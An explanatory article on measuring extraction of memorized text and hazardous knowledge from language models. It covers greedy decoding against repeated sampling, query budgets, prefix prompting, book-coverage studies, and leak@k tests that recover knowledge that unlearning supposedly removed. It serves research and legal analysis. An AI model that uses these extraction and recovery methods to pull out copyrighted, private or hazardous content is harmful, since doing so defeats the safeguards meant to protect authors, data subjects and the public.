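# How the elicitation method changes measured extraction rates, and how to report them

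## What an extraction rate measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text and sometimes reproduce parts of it word for word. An extraction rate is the share of tested items (passages, books, conversations, exam questions) for which a tester gets a model to output memorized text or hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. Lawyers cite these rates in copyright cases, and AI developers use them to judge how dangerous a model is.

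OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) is a brief in the copyright case that several news publishers have brought against the company. It puts verbatim copying of the publishers' articles at 0.00012% of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. It also reports that the publishers' experts, using over 250 million prompts, got parts of just under 2.6% of the articles out of OpenAI's models. Both figures may be right, even though the second is about 20,000 times the first, because one is a percentage of conversations and the other is a percentage of articles.

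### From tokens to the probability of a passage

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the text that a user or tester supplies, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. A decoding rule then picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give the example of a model that has just produced "Harry" and might continue with "Potter" or "Truman". Training determines how probable each continuation is, and the decoding rule determines whether the software always picks the more probable one (greedy decoding) or draws at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

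The probability of a whole passage follows by multiplication. For a passage of tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₗ after a prompt p, the generation probability is

P(passage | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₗ | p, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Suppose a model gives every token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9. The product is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so sampling would produce the passage roughly once in 200 attempts. Greedy decoding would produce it every time, because a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most likely one. At 0.99 per token, sampling would produce the passage in 60% of attempts, and at 0.5 the probability falls to about one in a quadrillion. Passage length also has a large effect. With the same model and 0.9 per token, shortening the passage from 50 tokens to 10 raises the probability of a match to 35%, an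 increase of almost 70 times.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

People often use "memorization", "regurgitation" and "extraction" interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion about rates. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) separates them for a legal audience. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Regurgitation occurs when the model produces such a copy, whatever the user intended. Extraction is regurgitation that the user set out to cause. If a student asks about a news story and the model returns three of its paragraphs, the model has regurgitated the story, but the student has not extracted it. It would be extraction if a lawyer pasted in the story's opening to get the rest and the model produced it.

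Lemley and Cooper use "regurgitation" only for the unintended case, while OpenAI's brief uses it for both ordinary chats and the publishers' deliberate attempts. A reader therefore has to check the experiment to find out which kind a "regurgitation rate" measures.

Memorization is a property of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that has memorized a sequence from its training data gives that sequence an unusually high probability. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that lands on 3 in 95% of throws. Nobody can yet identify the weights that hold a given article, so researchers infer memorization from what the model produces or from the probabilities it computes. They can miss some of it, because a model can hold text that a particular way of prompting never extracts. Cooper and Grimmelmann draw an analogy with Google Books, where Google has scanned every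 page of a book but permanently withholds one page in ten from display, so the database contains pages that no searcher will ever see.

### The five parts of an extraction procedure

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, define an extraction procedure as a fixed combination of five parts:

- A model, in one exact version. It also matters whether the tester runs the model alone or goes through a commercial service, because a service may filter out text that the model inside it has generated.
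- A decoding rule.
- A rule for selecting prompts. For each passage the tester might try only the 50 tokens that come before it in the original, or every opening stretch of the document up to some length, or a huge space of artificial prompts that a program searches for one that works.
- A score, normally the generation probability of the passage, or the combined probability of all versions within a stated number of differences. A tester with several prompts per passage also needs a way to merge their scores, such as keeping the highest.
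- A verification rule, which turns the score into a decision. Cooper and colleagues set the threshold by running the same procedure on comparable text that the model never saw.

Many published definitions are different settings of these parts. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists them. Under "discoverable memorization", the tester supplies the true prefix and looks for the exact continuation. "Extractable memorization" is much harder to meet because it requires a prompt that someone could construct without access to the training data. "Approximate memorization" tolerates differences up to some edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. The same model can have a different extraction rate under each definition.

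Lemley and Cooper make the same point about existing estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorize, which range from 0.1% to 10%. Each estimate is an average from one procedure on particular models and data, though it may sound like a fact about language models in general.

### The query budget and the denominator

Any published rate also depends on two choices that are not among the five parts. One is the query budget, the number of attempts the tester allows. The 50-token passage with a probability of 0.005 will almost certainly not appear in a single attempt but almost certainly will in a thousand. Some definitions include the budget. Xiong and colleagues list one, "(n, p)-discoverable extraction", which counts a passage if it appears at least once in n completions with a probability of at least p. Cooper and colleagues now want the budget in the definition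 of extractable memorization too, because a passage can show clear signs of memorization and still be impossible to extract in practice. At a generation probability of 10⁻²¹, a tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

The other choice is what to divide by. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 articles, cuts each into 100 passages and prompts the model 100 times for each passage. Twenty articles yield one passage each, and each of those passages comes out once. The tester could truthfully report that the model reproduced part of 2% of the articles, that it reproduced 0.02% of the passages, or that 0.0002% of its outputs contained a match. The largest figure is 10,000 times the smallest, though all three describe the same test. OpenAI's two figures are hard to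 compare partly because one is a share of conversations and the other a share of articles. The choice of conversations is also in dispute. In The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026), the publishers ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations at all.

### Three questions behind one number

Readers of an extraction rate usually want to know whether the content is in the model's weights, whether a determined person can extract it, or how often ordinary users receive it. Each question needs a different experiment.

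A tester with access to the model's probabilities can check whether a passage is in the weights by computing the passage's generation probability and comparing it with the probabilities of similar unseen text. The tester doesn't need to generate any text, and the budget doesn't affect the result. Even a very small probability can be good evidence that the passage is in the weights if unseen text always scores lower.

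How much a determined person can extract depends heavily on the sampling budget, as an experiment by Cooper and colleagues shows. They used Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published, and scored overlapping 50-token passages across the whole of *The Da Vinci Code*, each time giving the model the preceding 50 tokens. Passages with enough probability to count as memorized covered 68.5% of the book. Passages that someone sampling up to 100,000 times would see with at least 95% probability covered 12.3%. So more than half the novel counts as memorized but can't be reliably extracted by sampling with that budget. Other methods can do better. Cooper and colleagues note that a search procedure from their earlier work recovers low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 samples.

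Neither percentage has much bearing on ordinary users, who rarely type in 50 tokens of a thriller and ask for the next 50. How often they receive memorized text depends on what they ask for and on the filters around the model, and measuring it requires a fair sample of real conversations. Lemley and Cooper describe this frequency as poorly understood and seldom studied. OpenAI's 0.00012% is an attempt to measure it. The 2.6% instead reflects what a determined person could extract, since the publishers' experts had non-public models and special settings. OpenAI presents both figures as evidence that copying is rare, but a model that has memorized a lot of text can still have a low rate in ordinary chats, and the 2.6% includes only what those experts' procedures extracted.

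Whether an output could replace the original in the market also matters in copyright law, but an extraction rate doesn't measure it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, points out that this question is separate from whether the model memorized the text and whether anyone can extract it.

### Hazardous knowledge

Cooper and colleagues wrote their definition for text, but most of it also applies to tests of dangerous knowledge. The tester still chooses a model, a decoding rule, a set of prompts, a budget and a denominator. But the tester now scores whether the model answered a question correctly or solved a task, using an answer key, a human grader or a program that checks the result. There is no original text to compare the output with, and two correct explanations of the same laboratory technique may not share a sentence.

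Interpreting an extraction rate therefore requires knowing how often guessing would succeed. A model that picks at random on a test with four options per question will score 25% on average, but its chance of guessing 50 consecutive tokens is negligible. A 30% success rate would be a striking result for verbatim passages but barely above chance on the multiple-choice test.

It also becomes unclear what a correct answer reveals about the weights, because the model may have memorized a document that contains the answer or worked it out from textbook chemistry. That difference would be decisive for a copyright claim but hardly matters for safety, since the person asking gets the same information either way. The safety question is therefore whether the model can produce the answer, rather than whether the answer is stored in its weights.

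Probabilities multiply across the steps of a task, as they do across tokens. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task in 35% of attempts. A tester who counts only completed tasks will report 35%, while one who allows several attempts, or lets the model check its work, will report considerably more.

### Why a success is stronger evidence than a failure

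Under Cooper and colleagues' definition, the verification rule leads either to a claim that the model memorized the passage or to no claim, never to a claim that the model did not memorize it.

A successful extraction is strong evidence of memorization because a model is very unlikely to produce a long passage by chance. The usual minimum in the field is 50 tokens, which Cooper puts at roughly 37 words. But the prompt must not supply the text. Cooper's simplest example of a prompt that does is "Repeat after me" followed by the first line of a Harry Potter novel. Cooper and colleagues tested this at scale on a model whose training data is public. The model repeated 70.1% of the passages it had trained on and 70.6% of passages it had never seen. Because these rates are nearly the same, the successes are not evidence of memorization.

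Some critics think the prompt contributes too much to the output, even in serious experiments. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Cooper and Grimmelmann, joked that one could find a *New York Times* article on a toothpick by measuring it in exactly the right way, and proposed suing the toothpick company. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that proof of memorization should be kept separate from proof of copying in the legal sense. By Lemley and Cooper's account, it also compares extraction to brain scans, from which a separate system has to reconstruct the image a person saw. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, because the model under test generates the text itself, and that a proper control rules out the prompt as the source. This reply seems right on the technical point. A toothpick would yield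 an unpublished article as readily as a published one, and a comparison with unseen text is designed to detect that. The reply does not answer the legal argument for keeping the two kinds of proof separate.

A failed extraction is much harder to interpret. Lemley and Cooper describe giving Llama 3.1 70B a short piece of the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and getting back a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book. They then tried the same procedure, with prompts of various lengths, on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. The model produced a plausible story that was not Kadrey's text, but it named the hero, James Stark, who did not appear in the prompt. The model had evidently retained something from the book. This experiment cannot settle whether it also memorized any of the book's sentences, because another prompt or decoding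 rule might extract them.

Failed extraction attempts are still worth counting. If a large, representative sample of ordinary conversations contains no copying, that is direct evidence that ordinary users rarely receive memorized text. If a tester samples 1,000 times from one prompt and never sees a given passage, they can conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 0.3% per sample. This limit applies only to that prompt and decoding rule, and including a longer piece of the original in the prompt may raise the probability above it.

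## Greedy decoding and repeated sampling

Much of the early research on extraction prompted the model with a prefix from a training document and checked whether a single greedy attempt reproduced the exact text that followed (the suffix). Google and Meta used the same test in their reports on Gemini and Llama 3. But chatbots usually sample, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. Greedy decoding can overstate or understate what such a user could extract, depending on the passage and how often they ask.

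### Decoding rules

At each step a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them.

One adjustment is the temperature, T. The software divides each logit by T before the conversion, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

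P_T(v) = P(v)^(1/T) / Σᵤ P(u)^(1/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over every token u in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and as T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 1, it is greedy decoding. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 0.9.

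### Three invented suffixes

Suppose a tester has three 50-token suffixes and samples at temperature 1 with no cut-off. The model ranks every token of suffix A first, with a probability of 0.99 each. Suffix B has the same ranks and probabilities except at one token, which the model ranks second with a probability of 0.4. The model also ranks every token of suffix C first, but with a probability of only 0.5 each.

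| Suffix | Generation probability | Greedy decoding | Chance of a match in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605 | match | 99.99% |
| B | 0.99⁴⁹ × 0.4 ≈ 0.244 | no match | 94% |
| C | 0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | match | about 1 in 10¹⁴ |

Greedy decoding counts A and C and misses B. Sampling would produce B in about one attempt out of four and would never produce C. The greedy test checks only whether each token ranks first, not by how much. If even one token ranks second, the passage fails the test, because the software appends the wrong token and the model continues from there. C is an extreme case, and the earlier passage with 0.9 per token is a milder, more realistic one.

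The sampling settings also matter. Suppose that in B the wrong token has a probability of 0.5 and many other tokens share the remaining 0.1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises B's generation probability from 0.24 to about 0.39, because the 49 safe tokens become almost certain and the many other tokens lose almost all their probability. At temperature 0, B is impossible because the model always generates the wrong token.

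### How many queries it takes

Let p be the generation probability of a suffix. One query misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one match is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To reach a chosen certainty c, the tester needs

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

The first match comes after 1/p queries on average, but when p is small, that many queries give only a 63% chance of a match. A 95% chance takes about 3/p queries.

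Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show a real passage that behaves like suffix B. EleutherAI's Pythia 12B ranks the first 36 tokens of the true suffix first and the 37th second. Given the correct 37th token, it ranks all the rest first. Greedy decoding therefore picks the wrong 37th token and never returns to the true suffix, while top-k sampling with k = 40 produces the whole suffix with a probability of 16.2%, or once in about six queries on average. Six queries give a 65% chance of at least one match, and 17 give a 95% chance.

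Another of their examples is the Wikipedia entry on the Japanese handball player Yoshihiro Nikawadori. Greedy decoding puts him at the 1984 Olympics instead of the 1988 Games, and sampling produces the exact text 9% of the time.

A tester with access to the model's probabilities doesn't have to run these queries. The tester can feed the true text into the model, a technique called teacher forcing, and multiply the probabilities of the true tokens to get the chance that one query produces the text. The formula then gives the number of queries needed for any chosen certainty. Hayes and colleagues checked this by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B. The observed frequencies matched the predicted ones.

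### What Hayes and colleagues measured

Their main experiment used 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus, which is part of the Pile, the public dataset used to train the Pythia models. Each prefix and suffix had 50 tokens, and they sampled using top-k with k = 40 and a temperature of 1. Their measure is the "(n, p)-discoverable extraction" mentioned earlier, where p is the certainty written as c above.

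Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With sampling and no limit on queries, the maximum rates were 9.04% and 16.07%.

These maxima are somewhat suspect because they depend on the top-k cut-off. With enough samples, a suffix will appear if, and only if, all of its tokens rank among the model's top 40. So 9.04% is the share of emails whose 50 suffix tokens all rank in the top 40. Without a cut-off, every suffix would have some tiny probability, and the maximum would be 100%. No real tester would reach 9.04%. With 500,000 queries per email and a required certainty of 90%, the rate for Pythia 2.8B was 4.4%. The same procedure produced 0.3% of unseen emails from a spam-filtering dataset, so most of the 4.4% is probably memorization, although those emails are only a rough match for Enron's. The 4.4% is a better figure to compare with the greedy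 rate of 1.3%.

Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If the tester requires 99.9% certainty of a match, the sampling rate for Pythia 2.8B stays below the greedy rate until about 169 queries. With a required certainty of 50% it does so until about 17. These sound like separate findings, but both work out to the same generation probability, about 4%. Any combination of n and c amounts to a threshold on the generation probability:

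p ≥ 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

About 1.3% of the emails had a generation probability of at least 4%, which happens to be the same share that greedy decoding extracted. A user who stops after five attempts has a 50% chance of seeing a smaller share. With fewer than ten queries and a high required certainty, the extraction rate was close to zero. This matters to a company that limits how often customers can repeat a query.

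The decoding rule can change which model appears riskier. Pythia 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B are similar in size, and both were trained on the Pile. Pythia 1B had the higher greedy rate, at 0.76%, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling at every number of queries, for the same required certainty. This can happen because the greedy test counts only passages in which every token ranks first, however narrowly. One model can have more of these passages while the other has more passages with a high overall probability.

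The ranking of sampling settings can also reverse as the number of queries grows. At a required certainty of 10%, a single query with k = 2 extracted about 1.5% of the emails from Pythia 2.8B, more than either greedy decoding or k = 40. With more queries, k = 40 overtook k = 2. A small k concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, which helps in the first few attempts, but it rules out every passage that contains a token ranked below the top k.

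### Larger models

Pythia and GPT-Neo date from 2021 to 2023 and are very small by current standards. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on OLMo 2, a more recent family with public training data, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages. It counts a passage as extracted if the model's probability of generating it is at least 0.001. Lemley and Cooper consider one match in 1,000 attempts strong evidence of memorization in this kind of experiment. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, greedy decoding extracted 0.61% of the passages word for word, and the probability test counted 1.42% as extracted. Both rates are higher if near-verbatim copies are included. Rates on Wikipedia text that was not in the training data stayed close to zero.

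The same work includes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B reproduces verbatim about once in seven attempts, although greedy decoding does not reproduce it.

Both groups report that the gap between greedy decoding and sampling grows with model size. In the Enron experiment, the gap between the greedy rate and the maximum rate grew from 7.7 percentage points for Pythia 2.8B to 13 for Pythia 12B, but as a ratio it shrank from about seven times the greedy rate to about five. A correction factor from one model would therefore be wrong for another.

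In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used generation probabilities to study memorization of whole books. For some titles, they found ten times more memorization in Llama 3 and later models than in their worst-case estimates. This comparison doesn't show how much greedy decoding alone would have missed.

### Passages that greedy decoding misses by a few tokens

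A passage can't be very probable if many of its tokens rank below first. Each such token has a probability of at most 0.5, so ten of them bring the passage's probability below 0.001. A 50-token suffix that meets the 0.001 threshold can therefore have at most nine tokens that don't rank first.

In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) turn this count into a measure called k/n-correction. They give the model the true text before each token of an n-token suffix, and k is the number of tokens that the model does not rank first. Suffixes A and C both have k = 0, and B has k = 1.

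They tested Pythia models on seven kinds of text from the Pile, with 1,000 samples each and suffixes of ten tokens. For Pythia 6.9B, 10.5% of the suffixes had k = 0, 8.2% had k = 1 and 10.6% had k = 2. More than 40% of the suffixes from GitHub code had k = 0, far above the average. The average k fell as the models grew.

To extract the near misses without repeated sampling, Chen and Shokri compare the model with a much smaller one, Pythia 70M, at every step. The small model stands in for one that has not memorized the text. Among the large model's 20 most probable tokens, their method picks the one with the highest score:

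score = P_large / (0.75 × P_small + 0.25)

A token that has a high probability in both models is probably common English. One that has a high probability only in the large model may come from the training data. Suppose the wrong token in suffix B has a probability of 0.5 in both models, while the right one has 0.4 in the large model and 0.05 in the small one. The wrong token scores 0.8 and the right one about 1.4, so the method picks the right token on the first attempt.

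On real text it seldom works this well. With Pythia 6.9B it extracted an average of 9.1% of the suffixes with k = 1 and 0.2% of those with k = 2. It extracted only 87.1% of those with k = 0, all of which greedy decoding extracts. Multiplying these averages out suggests that the method alone extracts slightly fewer suffixes than greedy decoding, roughly 9.9% against 10.5%. It is useful as a second test alongside greedy decoding, which can never extract a suffix with k above 0. Drawing ten samples and choosing the best, or running a small beam search (which follows several candidate continuations at once), took more compute and did not do significantly better.

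The evidence doesn't support Chen and Shokri's description of the other 89.5% of suffixes as partially memorized. The category includes suffixes in which the model ranks most of the ten tokens wrongly, and any competent model will rank some tokens of an unfamiliar sentence first. Their k values come from training text only, so it isn't clear how unseen text would score. Ten tokens is also short, and Cooper and colleagues found that greedy decoding reproduced ten-token suffixes from unseen Wikipedia articles about a quarter as often as those from training articles. The k value also doesn't reflect how probable each token is, so suffix C counts as better memorized than B, even though B is some 270 trillion times more likely to appear.

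### Models that are supposed to have forgotten

Developers sometimes use unlearning methods to try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Leak@k* that the usual benchmarks use greedy decoding to test whether the knowledge is gone. A method could pass this test by making the right answer the second most likely instead of the most likely, and a user could still get it by sampling.

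For each question about the forgotten material they sample 200 answers and score each between 0 and 1. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k. If every answer is simply right or wrong, and m of the 200 are right, the estimate is

leak@k = 1 − C(200 − m, k) / C(200, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no right one. The formula does the same job as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, but it requires actual samples, because a right answer can take many wordings and there is no single suffix to score.

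One of their benchmarks, TOFU, consists of questions about 200 invented authors. Llama 3.2 1B first learned about all of them, and then various unlearning methods tried to remove 20. A language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. These are the results at temperature 1 with no cut-off:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
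| After NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| After BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| After LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
| After RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |

LoUK looks nearly perfect with one answer per question but leaks 60% of the time with 128. The model in the last row, which never saw the 20 authors and can only be guessing, gets 62%. LoUK and BLUR-NPO score below it at every k, so their results are no evidence that any knowledge survived. NPO scores above it, as does an older method, GradDiff, at 0.835. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. That holds for NPO and GradDiff, though they exceed the guessing model by much less than their raw scores suggest.

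The result for RULE-GradDiff, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, is odd in the opposite direction. A model that had only lost its information about the authors should answer correctly by chance as often as a model never trained on them, but the RULE-GradDiff model almost never does. Perhaps it no longer produces plausible answers to such questions, or perhaps it was trained to avoid the correct answers, which would require it to retain some trace of them.

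On a second benchmark, built from BBC news articles, NPO's score rose from 0.23 with one answer to 0.94 with 128. The published table for that benchmark omits the model that never saw the articles. That comparison matters because a model can produce a correct answer without having seen the article. One of the paper's example questions is which new number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the model without access to the article produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples.

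Repeated sampling makes guessing more of a problem on multiple-choice tests. Random guessing among four options gives at least one correct answer in ten attempts 94% of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues also ran leak@k on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The score rose with k for one unlearning method and stayed at 26% for NPO, which is about what chance gives on a single attempt. They had no model without the hazardous knowledge for comparison.

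The harm from repeated sampling also depends on whether the person asking can recognise the right answer. Hayes and colleagues justify repeated queries with the example of a credit card number, which a thief can check. A person who receives 128 different accounts of an obscure author's life, one of them correct, has learned very little. For facts that nobody can check, the score at k = 1 is closer to the actual harm.

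The top-p cut-off had more effect than the temperature. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely rose with k even at a temperature of 1, because such a low cut-off often leaves only the most likely token. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the methods mostly ranked the same as under greedy decoding. However, LoUK beats BLUR-NPO at k = 64 and loses to it at k = 128.

Later papers use the metric too. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses it with k = 64, alongside tests that briefly retrain the model on the forgotten data. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) reports that one version of its unlearning method matches the score of the model that never saw the data, which is a better target than a score of zero.

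Other methods besides sampling can find what greedy decoding misses in these models. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a greedy rule restricted to tokens relevant to the attribute in question. It recovered 97% of the postcodes that one model had supposedly forgotten, although models unlearned with NPO resisted it fairly well. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026), greedy recall of planted text fell from 100% to 60% after unlearning. When the testers supplied the true text at each step, the model still ranked the correct next token first 96% of the time. They had no baseline for text the model never saw, so they do not treat the 96% as a measure of memorization. It does show that the model kept its ability to predict the text one token at a time, even though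 greedy recall fell.

### Is greedy decoding still worth using?

Testers usually justify greedy decoding on the grounds that it takes little compute, gives the same result every time and allows comparison with earlier reports. Carlini and colleagues, who popularised the test, also argued in 2022 that random sampling is "antithetical" to maximizing extraction (quoted by Hayes and colleagues). This is often right for a single attempt, since greedy decoding always produces suffix A and sampling produces it only 60% of the time, but the argument fails when the tester can try again.

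For exact matches on a model with open weights, saving compute is no longer a reason to prefer greedy decoding. Teacher forcing takes as little compute, because it needs only one pass over the text, and it is as repeatable, because it involves no randomness. From the same pass, the tester can also see which tokens rank first and work out the greedy result along with the probability. The stored token probabilities cover other prefix and suffix lengths, and recalculating for another temperature or cut-off takes little compute. A greedy result is only a yes or a no, so a tester who finds that unseen text sometimes passes the greedy test can't raise a threshold to exclude it.

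A better argument for greedy decoding is that years of published extraction rates use it, and only a new greedy rate can be compared with them. But greedy rates don't reliably show which model leaks more under repeated queries. Pythia 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B, for example, switch order when the measurement changes from greedy decoding to repeated queries.

Greedy decoding makes most sense for commercial services that do not return token probabilities. If a passage has a generation probability of 1%, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of generating it at least once, so testing 10,000 passages would take three million queries. Greedy decoding takes 10,000, provided the service allows a temperature of 0. This makes it a sensible first screen, and the tester can use the rest of the budget to sample the passages it missed.

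## Prompting with the original text, and with ordinary requests

The Enron experiment, like most research on extraction, used prompts copied from the training data. Such prompts are good at revealing what a model has memorized. A request for a tutorial or a short story usually contains none of the original text, and models output much less memorized text in response.

### The 50-token prefix test

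The standard test has four steps:

1. The tester picks a 100-token passage that was in the model's training data.
2. They give the model the first 50 tokens as a prompt, with no instructions.
3. They check whether the model continues with exactly the other 50 tokens, or compute the probability that it would.
4. They repeat this for thousands of passages and divide the number of successes by the number of passages.

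*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* includes a slightly shorter example from *The Great Gatsby*. Given the first 25 tokens of the sentence that calls Tom and Daisy careless people, Llama 1 30B has a 35% chance of producing the next 32 tokens exactly. At that rate, an exact match takes about three attempts on average.

The test requires the tester to already have the text. This suits an audit, such as a publisher checking its own articles, but it is a poor model of theft. As Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues point out, anyone trying to extract a whole book this way would need at least half of it for the prompts. They might also need 1,000 attempts for each 50-token piece, and could not tell which attempt was right. The test therefore shows what is in the weights, rather than what a person without the text could extract.

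The test also assumes that the model continues whatever text it receives. Models do this after their first stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next token of ordinary documents. Developers then train chatbots further to answer requests, and the software puts each message inside a chat template, hidden markers that separate the user's message from the reply. A chatbot given half a paragraph may well comment on it instead of finishing it.

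Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, ran prefix tests on chat-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Putting the prefix inside the chat template substantially lowered measured memorization for every model and prefix length. The weights were the same with and without the template, so the models had not memorized any less. For this reason, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues left the template out of their main experiments, and Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tested only models without chat training.

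A single hidden token can change the measured extraction rate. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues repeated the Enron experiment on Pythia 1B with the marker that normally begins a document. The maximum rate under sampling rose from 5.27% to 5.52%, while the greedy rate fell from 0.76% to 0.74%. These changes are small, but a tester who includes the marker in one experiment and omits it from another will find a difference that isn't due to the models.

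### Whole books

Researchers usually apply the test to random passages and report an average. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues did this first, with Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They drew ten passages from each of 4,000 books and repeated this three times. About 0.6% of the passages had a generation probability of at least 0.001 in Llama 3.1 70B, the highest rate of any model they tested.

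This average is of little use to an author who wants to know about one book, so the same researchers measured 200 books separately on 14 open-weight models. They picked half of the books deliberately, including bestsellers and works by authors who were suing Meta, and the other half at random. Earlier versions of the paper covered 36 and then 50 books.

Their procedure moves a 100-token window through the book, ten characters at a time. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. A suffix counts as extracted if its generation probability is at least 0.001, with top-k sampling at k = 40 and a temperature of 1. To reach this threshold, the model must give the true tokens a probability of about 87% each on average (a geometric mean). The result for the whole book is its coverage:

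coverage(τ) = (characters inside at least one suffix with probability ≥ τ) / (all characters in the book)

Here τ is the chosen threshold. These are some of the results at τ = 0.001:

| Book | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 2.6% | 34.8% | 96.3% | 58.2% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 12.5% | 73.6% | 88.8% | 26.9% |
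| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 16.2% | 67.3% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| *The Hobbit* | 2.0% | 19.8% | 68.7% | 10.6% |
| *The Alchemist* | 2.9% | 11.9% | 49.1% | 5.8% |
| *Beloved* | 0.5% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.4% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the 200 books, like *Sandman Slim*, have coverage below 2% even in Llama 3.1 70B, and much of the text extracted from them is copyright notices and other boilerplate. The highly memorized books are mostly famous ones, which other websites quote at length. Coverage can also differ widely between books by the same author. Llama 3.1 70B has 14.3% coverage of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and none of his memoir *The Beautiful Struggle*.

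Model size explains only part of the variation. Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B are nearly the same size, and Meta trained both on Books3, but the newer model has almost three times the coverage of *Harry Potter*. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B has higher coverage than Llama 1 65B on *Harry Potter* but much lower coverage on *The Great Gatsby*. A ranking of models based on one book could easily be wrong for another.

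The 0.6% average and the 96.3% for *Harry Potter* differ partly because the researchers calculated them differently. Fifty tokens are roughly 150 to 200 characters, so with a step of ten characters, each character lies inside 15 to 20 suffixes and counts as covered if any one of them passes. Each passage has only one chance to count toward the average rate. But overlap alone cannot produce high coverage, since *Sandman Slim* reached only 0.4% under the same procedure.

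Coverage also depends on the threshold. For *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, it is 90.9% at a threshold of 0.01, 75.4% at 0.1 and 43.3% at 0.5. At 0.5, coverage includes only passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time when given the right 50 tokens. *The Da Vinci Code* has 10.1% coverage here but 68.5% in the later work, which used the same model and prefix length but a lower threshold, set from unseen text.

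### Longer prefixes

Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) showed in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that the extraction rate rises with the length of the prefix. They prompted the model with all but the last 50 tokens of training sequences of various lengths, and checked whether it produced those 50. They used the term "discoverability phenomenon" to describe how some memorized text appears only under favourable conditions, such as a long enough prompt. A longer prefix narrows down which document the text comes from, and this raises the probability of the true continuation.

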